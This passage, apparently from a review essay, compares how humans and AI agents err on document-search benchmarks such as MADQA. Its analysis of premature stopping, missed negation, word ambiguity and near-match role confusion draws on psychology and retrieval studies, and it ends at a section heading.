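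*DocScope* (2026) tested four AI models in stages, first giving them only the correct pages, then adding descriptions of where the evidence was on each page, and finally adding the facts themselves. The models had the most difficulty extracting facts from the page. A similar test with people could highlight the relevant passage on each page. If this eliminated the few errors people still made in the oracle condition, those errors probably came from looking in the wrong part of the page.

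### What the gap says about agents and search

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* also uses the human oracle score to argue that retrieval is the main obstacle for agents. It reports no oracle score for agents, so the argument assumes that an agent given the correct pages would do about as well as a person. Results from other benchmarks make this doubtful. In *VELD-QA*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached only 81.7% with the correct pages. On tables from financial reports, the nine models averaged 28.9%. In OfficeQA Pro, agents also made errors when they had the correct documents. Agents' oracle scores on MADQA can't be inferred from these benchmarks, which use different questions, but the results show that the human score is a poor substitute for testing agents directly.

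Snowflake describes the difference as a gap of nearly 20% "that neither humans nor LLMs can close". People did close it when they were given the pages, so this can only apply to people and models that have to search. Even for them, the results do not show a fixed limit, because people and Gemini 3 Pro are equally accurate but often fail on different questions. Many questions that one missed could therefore be answered with the same search engine. People's retrieval and navigation failures also account for only 34 questions, or 6.8 points of the 17-point gap. Incomplete searches would add to this, but they can result from stopping too early as well as from a weak search engine.

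*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) treats the oracle score as a reference point rather than a maximum, because search results can include useful text next to the required passage. A person who browses a whole report may likewise find a definition or heading that is missing from the pages in the answer key. People's oracle score in MADQA was 99.4%, so the lack of such context can have lowered it only slightly, but it could matter more in a benchmark with longer or more technical documents.

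### Six examples of human error

The sorting rule cannot distinguish a missed "not" from a wrong calculation. For that, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* provides a table of six human mistakes, each with a different cause:

| Type of error | What the question asked for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negation blindness | Pants that MTM does not allow | The person listed the permitted ones |
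| Incomplete evidence | Whether a sodium level was normal | The person did not find the page with the normal range |
| Role conflation | The forensic scientist who approved a report | The person named the certifying scientist who signed the work order |
| Polysemy | A water-related act introduced by Pennsylvania | The person described a bridge opening instead of a law |
| Duration error | How long it took for deaths to decrease | The person gave a calendar year |
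| Ranking slip | The largest penalty in a legal case | The person gave the second-largest |

The table has one example of each type. The paper calls these "common failure modes" but does not report how many of the 86 wrong answers belong to each, so any of them could have occurred only once. The six examples cover only 7% of the wrong answers, and the team may have chosen them because they are easy to explain. Other types of error may be missing.

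The explanations are also partly guesses. The team suggests that the person who answered with the second-largest penalty was skimming or did not compare all the amounts, but a typing mistake or a misread digit would produce the same answer. To measure how common each type of error is, at least two people would have to classify all 86 wrong answers independently, using the search logs as well as the answers, and report how often they agreed.

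## Searching: how people look for evidence and why they stop too soon

People can miss a page because they search for words it does not contain or because they stop before reaching it. MADQA's logs of queries and page views suggest that people choose search words well. Studies of other kinds of search suggest that people have more trouble deciding when to stop, because they get no direct sign of what they have missed.

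### The first query

According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, people's first query found a correct document about 80% of the time. The paper also counts 118 questions on which the first query missed, which implies 76.4%. Most agents missed on 250 to 380 questions. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of them on this measure:

| | People | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First query found a correct document | 76–80% | About 70% |
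| Accuracy if stopped after one query | About 50% | About 12% |
| Found a correct document later, after a first miss | 93–97% | Over 90% |
| Final accuracy | 82.2% | 82.2% |

The paper treats the 38-point gap in the second row as evidence that people plan their searches better, but the first queries were not very different. After one query, Gemini 3 Pro had a correct document on about 70% of the questions but a correct answer on only 12%, so it usually kept searching with a correct document already in its results.

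The agent often had good reason to keep searching, because a page from the right report may not contain the answer, and the agent has no PDF viewer for turning to the next page. It may also have been checking an answer it already had. Much of the 38-point gap therefore probably comes from what counts as a step and from how soon people and the agent answer.

People did not always stop at the first correct document. Their first query found one for about three-quarters of the questions, but they answered only roughly half of the questions after a single query. When they kept searching after finding a correct document, they may have needed a second page, or may not have noticed that they had the right document.

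### After a query that misses

When the first query missed, people nearly always found a correct document later. The paper gives the recovery rate as about 97% in one place and about 93% in another, which means they never found one for either four or eight of the 118 questions. But people gave 11 wrong answers that cited no correct document. In at least three of these cases, therefore, a correct document had turned up but the person cited something else, and better search words would not have prevented the error.

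Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also recovered from more than 90% of their first misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered from 56% and GPT-4.1 Nano from 12%. To see why agents differed, the team measured how much each one changed its query from one search to the next. Software converted each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the distance between consecutive queries. The distance is 0 for identical queries and grows as the meaning changes. For example, changing "pants allowed" to "employee dress code" produces a larger distance than changing it to "pants permitted".

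The average distance was 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4.1 Nano, and agents that changed their queries more were generally more accurate. Bigger changes may not be the cause of the higher accuracy, since a stronger model is also better at reading the pages it finds. Still, an agent that repeats nearly the same keyword search will get nearly the same pages.

People were right on 86.4% of the questions they answered after one query and 79.5% of those that took several. Accuracy also fell from 86% on answers that took less than a minute to 68% on those that took more than ten. Hard questions take more queries and more time, so these differences don't mean that searching longer makes people less accurate. Because most answers that took more than ten minutes were still correct, a rule that made people give up at that point would have prevented more correct answers than wrong ones.

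### Measuring effort against accuracy

The MADQA team summarises the relation between effort and accuracy in one number, the Kuiper statistic (K). To calculate it, they put the questions in order from the fewest search steps to the most and mark each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They then go down the list and keep a running total of how far the results are above or below the average accuracy:

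D(k) = (y₁ − ȳ) + (y₂ − ȳ) + … + (yₖ − ȳ), starting from D(0) = 0

Here y is the mark for each question and ȳ is the average mark. K is the highest value of D minus the lowest.

Suppose someone answers six questions and, in order of effort, the results are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Four of the six are correct, so ȳ is 0.67. Each correct answer adds 0.33 to the running total and each wrong one subtracts 0.67:

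| Question, by effort | Result | Running total (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 |
| 1 | Correct | 0.33 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.67 |
| 3 | Correct | 1.00 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.33 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.67 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0 |

The highest value is 1.0 and the lowest is 0, so K = 1.0. K would be 1.33 if both wrong answers had come on the two longest searches, and 0.67 if they had come on the second and fifth questions. A high K means that right and wrong answers cluster at different levels of effort, usually with the wrong ones after long searches.

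Over MADQA's 500 questions, people had a K of 14.6. The agents' K ranged from 22.9, for a version of Gemini 3 Pro that writes code to search the collection, to 73.2, for GPT-5 Mini with keyword search. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* concludes that people "calibrate effort better". It reports that agents repeat slightly altered queries on questions they eventually get wrong.

The agents' high K values support that description, but a low K doesn't prove good judgement. Someone who got every question wrong, or every question right, would have a K of 0. GPT-4.1 Nano, with an accuracy of 19.5%, has a lower K (28.6) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35.1), which is right about four times as often. Good judgement can even raise K, because a sensible searcher spends longer on hard questions than on easy ones and will probably fail more often on the hard ones.

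Chance alone also produces a K above zero. If the number of searches were unrelated to whether an answer was right, 500 questions at 82% accuracy would give a K of about 11 on average, and above 15 about one time in twenty. People's K of 14.6 is within that range, so their accuracy may hardly depend on the number of searches. According to the paper, a low K can mean this instead of well-timed stopping. The paper also recommends comparing K only between systems that use similar tools, and people have an extra tool, the PDF viewer.

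K also cannot show whether a particular person stopped too soon, because it does not measure what they found against what was left to find.

### Giving up and settling for a good candidate

People left only about five of MADQA's 500 questions blank, so they rarely gave up openly. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of website tasks that depend on images, describes clearer cases of people stopping too soon. The seven students who provided its human baseline succeeded on 88.7% of 230 tasks and failed 26. Some stopped searching too early, while others misread the task, and one put an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wishlist. The paper does not count each kind of failure.

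In one task, students received a picture and had to find the post containing that exact image on a forum with 31,464 posts. On tasks like this, students often gave up after searching for five to ten minutes because they assumed the task was impossible.

That assumption had some basis, because 46 of the benchmark's 910 tasks (5.1%) are impossible, and the correct response to those is to say so and explain why. But failing to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are impossible, and people also fail to find the target in 10 of the other 95. If they declare a task impossible every time they find nothing, they will be wrong in 10 of 15 cases. The 10 is an invented figure, used only for illustration.

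In many shopping tasks, students had to find the cheapest or best-reviewed product but did not look through all the pages that might contain it. A student who makes this mistake has found a product and believes the task is finished, unlike one who gives up. If the cheapest blanket on the first page is $12, the student can't tell whether there is a $9 one on the fourth without checking the remaining pages or, if the site allows it, sorting by price.

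Koh and colleagues suggest that strong agents could do better than people on such tasks. An agent does not get bored on the fourth page, but it can still stop early if its instructions or step limit lead it to.

MADQA also has questions of this type. One asks which vehicles in a collection of brochures come with more than one upholstery design. Someone who finds two such vehicles has an answer that looks complete, and can't tell from those pages whether there is a third.

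### How much searchers think they have found

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) measured how much people can overestimate how well their searches work. They studied lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers had almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM full-text search system.

Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they wanted. The search for each request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, the share the lawyers had said they needed to defend the case.

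To find out what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron took random samples from parts of the collection that were likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents too, without knowing whether they were looking at a sample or at their own results. For the 40 requests analysed, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, and only one of the 40 reached 75%. Since the samples did not cover the whole collection, the true average may have been lower still.

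The lawyers may have mistaken relevant results for complete ones. On average, 79% of the documents in their results were relevant, so the searches looked successful, and the lawyers couldn't see the relevant documents they had missed. Blair and Maron tested this explanation and found that searches that satisfied a lawyer at the first attempt did contain a higher share of relevant documents (85.4%). But the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

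Most of the missing documents used different words from the search terms. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. Many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", especially if the writer might have been to blame. The minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here." In another example, the researchers searched the collection for a device called "trap correction" and found that other people called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They ran out of time after more than 40 hours, with more names still to find.

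Adding words to a query made this worse. When a search returned thousands of documents, the paralegals narrowed it by requiring another word, and each added word excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with two words. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the searcher thinks of the first word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it, and the chances for the second word are 50% and 60%. If these are independent, the chance that a search requiring both words finds a given relevant document is:

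0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about 13%

By default, MADQA's search engine also returns only pages that contain every word in the query, so a long, careful query can exclude the page it describes.

Most MADQA questions need only one page, and a person who has found it can ignore everything else. The lawyers needed most of the documents on a subject, so their experience is more relevant to questions that ask for a complete list, a total or a maximum, where missing one document can change the answer. The evidence comes from a single study of two lawyers and one collection, using software much older than today's. But the main reason for their overconfidence, that search results don't show what the search missed, applies to any search engine that shows only matches.

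### Missed second targets

Radiologists have discussed a related problem since the 1960s. After they find one abnormality in an image, they are more likely to miss a second, even one they would usually spot on its own. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that radiologists are satisfied by the first finding and stop looking. Many psychologists now call it "subsequent search misses", which does not assume a cause.

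The newest evidence for early stopping comes from *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), in which 60 people without medical training looked for faint, see-through faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph had no faces, one or two, and people clicked a button when they thought they had found them all. The researchers made three versions of each of 36 photographs, one with a face that was easy to find, one with a hard face and one with both. The hard face was the same in both versions that had it, so any difference in how often people found it came from the presence of the easy one.

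People found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when there was also an easy face. They also stopped sooner after finding the easy face. Searches that missed the hard face then lasted an average of 12.8 seconds, not counting the time spent reporting the easy face, compared with 16.5 seconds when the hard face was alone. People who generally kept looking longer after a first discovery found more hard faces (a correlation of 0.54).

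Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the task. They found 68.5% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with an easy one, so professional experience with images did not prevent the drop. However, the group was small, and they were searching for ghosts in a forest rather than tumours.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* calls the early-stopping explanation incorrect, based on an experiment with chest X-rays by Berbaum and colleagues. Radiologists in that experiment missed more abnormalities when the researchers added an obvious one to the image, but they spent just as long on the image in total. Hollingworth and colleagues reply that the total includes the time spent examining the first abnormality, which can hide a shorter search for the rest. A later study of chest CT scans, also by Berbaum's group, is consistent with this reply.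 Radiologists spent about 9 seconds longer on the part of the scan with the added abnormality and about 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan.

Early stopping is probably one of several causes of missed targets. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research and found some support for two other explanations. One is that finding a target leads people to look for more of the same kind, so they overlook a different kind. The other is that the first target keeps taking up attention and memory. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they found it.

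All three explanations could apply to documents. Someone who has found a sodium result may feel finished and not look for the normal range. Someone who has found one figure in a table may look for another table and skip a sentence that contains the second figure. Someone trying to remember a number may pay less attention to the next page. But none of these experiments used documents, and searching documents involves choosing search terms as well as looking. Researchers could use the MADQA logs for a first test. On questions that need several pages, they could compare how long people kept searching after the first correct page when they answered correctly and when they didn't.

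It is less clear whether telling people to expect more would help. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first. But in *Great expectations*, a study of how small differences in instructions affect visual search, people with high expectations found both targets in 53.1% of the images that had two, compared with 56.2% for people with low expectations, a difference that could be due to chance. A checklist that makes people name each piece of evidence they need may work better than telling them to keep looking, but these studies did not test one.

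### When more time helps

The five students in MERRIN, the web-search benchmark, answered 71.4% of questions correctly. Counting only answers given within five minutes lowered their accuracy to 59.2%, a difference of about six questions out of 49. This gives some idea of how many correct answers people would lose by stopping early.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people use extra time well. But the students chose how long to spend, so the result does not show what would happen if everyone had to continue. Students may have persisted on questions where they could tell they were getting close. Forcing them to spend ten minutes on the others might achieve much less.

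In that time, the students averaged only 2.9 searches and 2.9 page visits per question, compared with 9.1 searches and 3.5 visits for the best agent. Wang and colleagues also report that 38.1% of the students' sources were in the answer key, against 1.8% of the agent's. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the agent's covers about 64 web addresses per question, most of which it saw in search results but never opened, while the students' covers only the few sources they consulted. Both found roughly one of the key's sources per question. The students' higher accuracy therefore probably comes more from how well they used their sources, including videos, than from finding more of the right ones.

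Agents on MERRIN more often had the opposite problem and failed to stop. Gemini Deep Research, a Google agent built for long investigations, was still searching at the 15-minute limit on 33.1% of the questions, so it gave no answer to them. Google's Gemini Pro models, using their built-in search, exceeded the limit on tool calls on an average of 12.7% of the questions and also left those unanswered. The smaller Flash and Lite models exceeded it on only 3.1% and 0.4%, because they searched less and answered sooner.

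## Misreading words: missed negation, double meanings and confused roles

A person can search well and still answer wrongly because they misread a word in the question or on the page. Three of the six human mistakes described in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* look like this: a missed "not", a misunderstood "act" and a mix-up between two scientists. The MADQA team recorded these answers but did not test what caused them. Psychologists have produced similar mistakes in simpler experiments, which suggest possible causes and some ways to prevent such mistakes.

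### Overlooking a "not"

The person who was asked "What types of pants are not allowed at MTM?" missed the "not" and listed the pants that are allowed. Nothing alerted them to the mistake, because the question also makes sense without the "not" and the same dress code answers it.

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, began testing how people handle negative sentences in the 1950s. According to Evans and Johnson-Laird's *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (2003), people took longer to complete negative statements than positive ones, even when the statements were as simple as "__ is not an odd number". Those who could explain how they did it either translated "not odd" into "even", or ignored the "not" at first and then reversed their response.

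In 1972, Clark and Chase built a model of how people compare a sentence with a picture. They showed people a star and a cross, one above the other, with a sentence such as "The star is not above the cross", and asked whether the sentence was true. According to *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, the model assumes that people convert the sentence and the picture into the same abstract form, such as above(star, cross), and compare the two piece by piece. When the sentence contains "not", the model has people first check whether "the star is above the cross" fits the picture and then reverse the result, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe in *Verifying Negative Sentences*.

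Suppose the check takes time *a* when the words fit the picture and *m* longer when they don't, and that reversing the result takes an extra time *r*:

| Sentence | Picture | Time needed | Correct answer | Answer without the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the cross | Star on top | a | True | True |
| The star is above the cross | Cross on top | a + m | False | False |
| The star is not above the cross | Star on top | a + r | False | True |
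| The star is not above the cross | Cross on top | a + m + r | True | False |

If people work this way, they should recognise a false negative sentence faster than a true one. Wason and his colleague Sheila Jones found this pattern in 1963 with statements about numbers. True negatives also seem to cause more mistakes. *On an Alleged Truth/Falsity Asymmetry in Context Shifting Experiments* notes that Wason's participants made more errors on them, and Wang, Sun and colleagues found the same in one of their experiments. Someone who translates the sentence before looking at the picture should show the opposite timing, because a true sentence, once translated, fits the picture. Different studies have found each pattern, so people probably use both methods.

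The MADQA answer would make sense if the person looked for the pants that are allowed, found the list, and then forgot to switch to the ones that aren't.

Brain recordings also suggest that a "not" can take effect late. *Dogs Cannot Bark* describes an experiment in which people read sentences such as "a robin is not a tree" and "a robin is not a bird", with less than a second to judge them. The researchers measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is usually larger when a word doesn't fit what came before it. It was larger for "tree", even though that sentence is true. This may only mean that "robin" and "tree" are less closely related than "robin" and "bird", so it does not show that anyone misunderstood the sentence.

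Wang, Sun and colleagues measured accuracy as well as speed. They showed people a question for 1.5 seconds, then an answer next to a picture of two objects, such as a peeled apple and an unpeeled banana. People had to decide as quickly and accurately as they could whether the answer was true. They misjudged 4% of the positive answers and 12% of the negative ones. These figures leave out seven of the 64 participants, who were right less than 80% of the time, so the overall error rate was higher.

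The wording of the question seemed to change how people handled negation. After "Is the apple peeled?" and the answer "It isn't", 34 of the 57 remaining participants belonged to groups with the timing pattern of the reversing method. After "Which one isn't peeled?" and the answer "The apple", no group showed this pattern. The MADQA question has nearly the same form as "Which one isn't peeled?", so a forgotten reversal is a less convincing explanation. But this form did not make people detectably more accurate. They still made more mistakes with negatives, even when they apparently went straight to the negative meaning.

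People may also read the "not" and then forget it. *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item* tested how well people remembered that something was absent. After a week, they said about half the time that the absent things had been present, as if they were guessing. They made this mistake far less often after five minutes. People answered half of MADQA's questions within two minutes, and the question stayed at the top of the screen, so ordinary forgetting probably explains little.

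The "not" may instead get lost when people turn the question into a search. Natural queries such as "pants allowed" and "MTM dress code pants" leave it out. A person who then reads the page with only the query in mind will look for the wrong list. Researchers could use the MADQA logs to check whether people who left the "not" out of their queries were more likely to answer as if it weren't in the question.

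Several experiments show what makes negatives easier to understand. When people saw the sentence five seconds before the picture, they judged negative sentences as quickly as positive ones. In a self-paced study, people who spent longer reading a negative sentence judged it faster afterwards, presumably because they had already understood it. A negative is also easier to translate into a positive if it has only one opposite. "The door is not closed" means that the door is open, but "the coat is not red" leaves many possible colours. Context can also help. Wason found that people completed "Circle No. 7 is not red" faster when all the other circles were red, so a reader might have expected this one to be red too.

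Someone answering a MADQA question could apply this by restating it in positive words before searching. "Allowed" has one opposite, so "Which pants are not allowed?" can become "Which pants are banned?" "Disallowed" may be a poorer choice because it has a negative prefix. In *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality*, people listened to sentences that contained a negative prefix, a separate negative word or neither. When the sentence matched what it described, both kinds of negative lowered accuracy, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

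Rewording may not be enough to make rules with many conditions easy to understand. Wason and Jones found that civil servants understood complicated regulations more easily when they were presented as a tree of questions, in which each answer leads to the next relevant question. For a dress code, the first question might be whether the pants are jeans, and the next whether they have holes.

Benchmark designers could also reword questions to avoid "not", or print the word in bold as exam writers often do. This would probably raise the human score. But people ask questions containing "not" at work, and a test that left them out would not show how well people or agents handle them.

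### Choosing the wrong sense of a word

One question in MADQA is "What water-related act did Pennsylvania introduce?" The correct answer is a law, but one participant apparently took "act" to mean an action and answered that they "opened a bridge". That answer fits most of the question, since many bridges cross water and a state might open one. Only the word "introduce" clearly fits a law better than a bridge.

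Readers often don't notice that a word or sentence has a second meaning. In *The comprehension and verification of ambiguous sentences*, 40 undergraduates read sentences and decided whether a picture showed what each one meant. When the picture matched the meaning most people expected, they answered as quickly for ambiguous sentences as for unambiguous ones. They could find the other meaning when they needed it, but this took time. Someone who takes "act" to mean a deed may therefore feel no doubt, and so not consider that it could mean a law.

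Eye-tracking experiments show how the common meaning of a word competes with a less common one. Researchers record how long readers look at each word, since people tend to look longer at words that give them trouble. *The Effect of Salience on Chinese Pun Comprehension* describes an experiment with the word "crown", which more often means a royal ornament than a cap on a tooth. Some people read that a man with a toothache had a crown made by the best dentist in town, while others read the same sentence about a king.

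Readers looked longer at "crown" in the sentence about the man. The toothache had brought the dental meaning to mind, and it competed with the more common royal one. When the sentence was about a king, both meanings were plausible, and people read "crown" more quickly. They then slowed down at "made by the best dentist in town", probably because they had assumed it was a royal crown and had to reinterpret the word.

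The clue in MADQA's question also comes after the ambiguous word. Readers see "water-related act" before "did Pennsylvania introduce", so someone who has already taken "act" to mean a deed has to notice that "introduce" is an odd verb for it. That is a much weaker clue than the dentist at the end of the sentence about the king, which is hard to reconcile with a royal crown.

Related senses may also give less warning than unrelated ones. "Act" has related senses, since passing a law is a kind of deed, whereas a river bank and a savings bank have nothing to do with each other. *Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading* compared the two kinds of word. In the conditions below, the beginning of the sentence favoured the word's common sense. The later text then fitted either that sense or the less common one:

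| Where people looked | Later text fitted | Word with unrelated senses | Word with related senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ambiguous word | Common sense | 362 ms | 359 ms |
| The ambiguous word | Less common sense | 439 ms | 384 ms |
| The later text | Common sense | 1,782 ms | 1,867 ms |
| The later text | Less common sense | 2,041 ms | 2,035 ms |

When the later text didn't fit the sense they expected, people spent 77 milliseconds longer on words with unrelated senses and 25 milliseconds longer on words with related ones. The 25-millisecond increase could be chance, since it is about the same size as the uncertainty in each average. But related senses did cause some trouble, because the later text slowed people down by 168 milliseconds for those words, compared with 259 for words with unrelated senses. People answered 93% of the comprehension questions correctly, which suggests that a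 clear sentence usually prevents a lasting misunderstanding.

Using one sense of a word can also make another sense harder to understand. *The Mental Representation of Polysemy across Word Classes* describes an experiment by Klein and Murphy in which people judged whether phrases made sense. They accepted a phrase such as "shredded paper" faster and more often after reading "wrapping paper", where "paper" means the same material. Reading "shredded paper" did not give them the same help with "daily paper", where it means a newspaper. MADQA participants worked through batches of 25 questions, so an earlier question or page about another kind of "acts" could have made the legal sense slower to come to mind. Nothing published about this participant shows whether that happened.

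MADQA's keyword search cannot correct this kind of mistake, since a search for "Pennsylvania water act" can return pages that use "act" in either sense. Someone who reads "act" as a deed may also search for words such as "opened" or "built", which would lead away from the law. Alternatively, the participant may have understood the question, failed to find the law and settled for the bridge, which would produce the same typed answer.

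The most direct remedy is for the question writer to replace "act" with "law". A person answering the original wording can put their answer back into the question and check that it makes sense. "Pennsylvania introduced the opening of a bridge" sounds wrong, which could make them look again. The undergraduates' ability to recover a second meaning suggests that this check could work, although their experiment did not test it.

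### Accepting a near match

Another question asked which Forensic Scientist had approved a report. The participant named the Certifying Scientist who had electronically signed the work order. The two descriptions have much in common:

| Detail | In the question | The person named | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | Forensic Scientist | Certifying Scientist | Half the title |
| What they did | Approved | Signed electronically | Often done together |
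| Document | Report | Work order | Related documents |

People often accept near matches like this without noticing the difference. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know the Ark story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews research on the Moses illusion and adds four experiments. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the illusion in 1981 with questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", where the correct name is Noah. They warned people that some questions might contain an error, but people who knew the correct facts still gave answers like "two" to 52.3% of the faulty questions. The illusion depended on how similar the wrong name was to the right one.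 Biblical names such as Abraham could fool people, but "Nixon" did not.

The leading explanation is partial matching, the idea that people compare only some parts of a question with what they remember and accept it once enough of them fit. They would accept the question with "Moses" in it because "Moses", "animals", "two of each kind" and "Ark" all belong to familiar Bible stories. They would notice the error with "Nixon" because Nixon shares too little with Noah.

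An alternative explanation is that people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the researcher meant to ask. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some people to ignore small errors and others to point them out. If people normally noticed the error and chose to overlook it, ignoring errors should have taken an extra step. But those told to ignore errors were faster and made fewer mistakes.

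Speckmann and Unkelbach also made politeness a less likely explanation by giving people a correct way to object. Half of their 40 questions contained an error, and every question had four possible answers, including one saying that nobody could answer it as written. In their first experiment, 98 students gave answers like "two" to 49% of the faulty questions, and in the second, 200 people online did so 53% of the time. The online participants later had to name the correct person or thing from each question. For the questions where they could, the figure was still 52%, so ignorance was not the main cause.

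Money helped only a little. In the last two experiments, more than 600 students could earn up to €6, up to €12 or nothing on top of their basic pay. Those with a bonus gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. A "don't know" response cost nothing. The table gives the average number of responses to the 20 faulty questions:

| Largest possible bonus | Fooled | Recognised the error | "Don't know" |
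|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| €6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| €12 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 2.4 |

People offered the larger bonus fell for about one fewer error in every 20 than people offered no bonus. More than half of this improvement came from extra "don't know" responses. They also recognised slightly more errors, but that could be chance. A human baseline that pays bonuses for correct answers may therefore still contain many near-match mistakes. Bonuses could do more to reduce mistakes caused by rushing.

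In the Moses illusion experiments, the question contained an error and people answered from memory, whereas in the MADQA mistake the question was correct and the misleading detail was in a document. Partial matching could still explain the MADQA mistake, because the person had to decide whether the description in the question was close enough to the one on the page, but no one has shown that it does.

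The participant may also have noticed the different titles and decided that they meant the same job. Someone who doesn't know how a forensic laboratory divides its work has no strong reason to think that a "certifying" scientist and a "forensic" one are different people, especially since a signature often means approval. If so, the error came from a lack of knowledge, and reading the question more carefully would not have prevented it.

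Some conditions weaken the Moses illusion. Experts are less likely to fall for it in their own field, and people notice more errors when the text is harder to process. In one experiment, a fishy smell helped, apparently because people associate it with suspicion. Emphasis may matter as well. Erickson and Mattson tried the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", which puts the wrong name first, and asked people whether it was true. The rate at which people missed the error fell to 26.5%. This version changed both the position of the name and the type of answer, so position alone may not explain the improvement.

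For a question about a role, a person could copy down the full title and the action ("Forensic Scientist, approved") and compare each word with the page before answering. Removing the similar title would help more. This may have happened in the oracle condition, if it left out the work order with the Certifying Scientist's name.

### Misread requests in WebArena

The computer science students who provided WebArena's human baseline made similar mistakes on websites. They failed 37 of their 170 tasks. Zhou and colleagues examined recordings and attributed half of these failures, about 18 or 19, to three kinds of mistake. Some students misunderstood the request, for example by giving the travel distance instead of the travel time. Some gave incomplete answers, such as a customer's name without the email address. Others did only part of the work, such as filling in some of the details for a new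 product. Zhou and colleagues give one total for all three, so the number of misread requests is unknown.

Giving the distance instead of the time looks like another near match. One WebArena task asks for the walking and driving times between a cinema and a museum, and the correct answers are 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car. Someone who looks up both routes correctly but copies the distances gets only the type of measurement wrong. In VisualWebArena, the student who put an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wishlist had likewise found the item but saved it in the wrong place.

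An incomplete answer can also feel finished because part of it is right. WebArena gives no credit for such an answer, so if a task asks for a name and an email address, the answer must include both. The human success rate therefore counts some partly correct work as failure. A person could catch missing parts by checking the answer against each part of the request before submitting, but the students' results don't show how much this would help.

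In the remaining, more serious failures, students did something quite different from what the task required. Missing knowledge may explain some of these. Zhou and colleagues point out that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add changes to shared code) or how to create a product in an online shop's management system. The students probably knew what a merge request was, but not necessarily how to create a product.

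The students failed 20 of the 79 tasks that required an answer in words (25%) and 17 of the 91 that required them to reach a page or change something (19%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Whether AI models misread words too

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* suggests that some of these mistakes are mainly human. Of the 86 questions people got wrong, 24 were ones that at least 70% of the 17 AI models (12 or more) got right. The paper attributes these human failures to limits such as fatigue and negation blindness, which implies that most models coped with the "not" in the pants question. But it does not list the 24 questions or say how many contain a negative. At least six models missed each of the other 62, so most of the questions people got wrong were also hard for many models.

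Strong models also misread pages they have found, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about as many comprehension failures as people did. But those totals include every kind of mistake made after finding a correct page, so they don't show that people and Claude misread the same things.

The image study by Kang and colleagues includes newer models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Of its 960 questions, 96 come from NegBench, a benchmark that tests whether models understand negation in image descriptions.

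Among 518 questions that people answered correctly when they read the question first and had unlimited viewing time, only two were missed by at least nine of the 11 strongest models that process the image and question together. So at most two NegBench questions were both easy for people and hard for nearly all of these models. Negation also did not give the models much of an advantage. Of the questions that they got right and most people missed, 76% came from three benchmarks that do not focus on negation, and the rest came from the other seven, including NegBench.

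This is encouraging evidence about strong models, but the task was much easier than MADQA's. Each question had one image and two possible answers, whereas an agent in MADQA has to keep track of a "not" while it writes queries and reads up to five pages per query. Group results can also hide the weaknesses of individual models, some of which missed hundreds of the 960 questions.

Pairs of questions that differ only in the critical words would give a more direct comparison. Each pair would use the same documents:

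| Possible mistake | Original question | Paired question | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed negation | Which pants are not allowed? | Which pants are allowed? | The list of allowed pants in answer to both |
| Wrong sense | Which water-related act did Pennsylvania introduce? | Which water-related law did Pennsylvania introduce? | More correct answers with "law" |
| Confused roles | Which Forensic Scientist approved the report? | Which Certifying Scientist signed the work order? | The Certifying Scientist's name in answer to both |

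An agent can answer both questions in a pair because nothing carries over from one question to the next. A person who saw both would notice the difference, so researchers would have to give each version to a different group and compare the results. They would also need many pairs. If people overlook a "not" in 5% of negative questions, they would make about five such mistakes on a test with 100 negative questions, with a 95% margin of error of roughly four either way.

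## Mistakes with values: durations, rankings, counts and units

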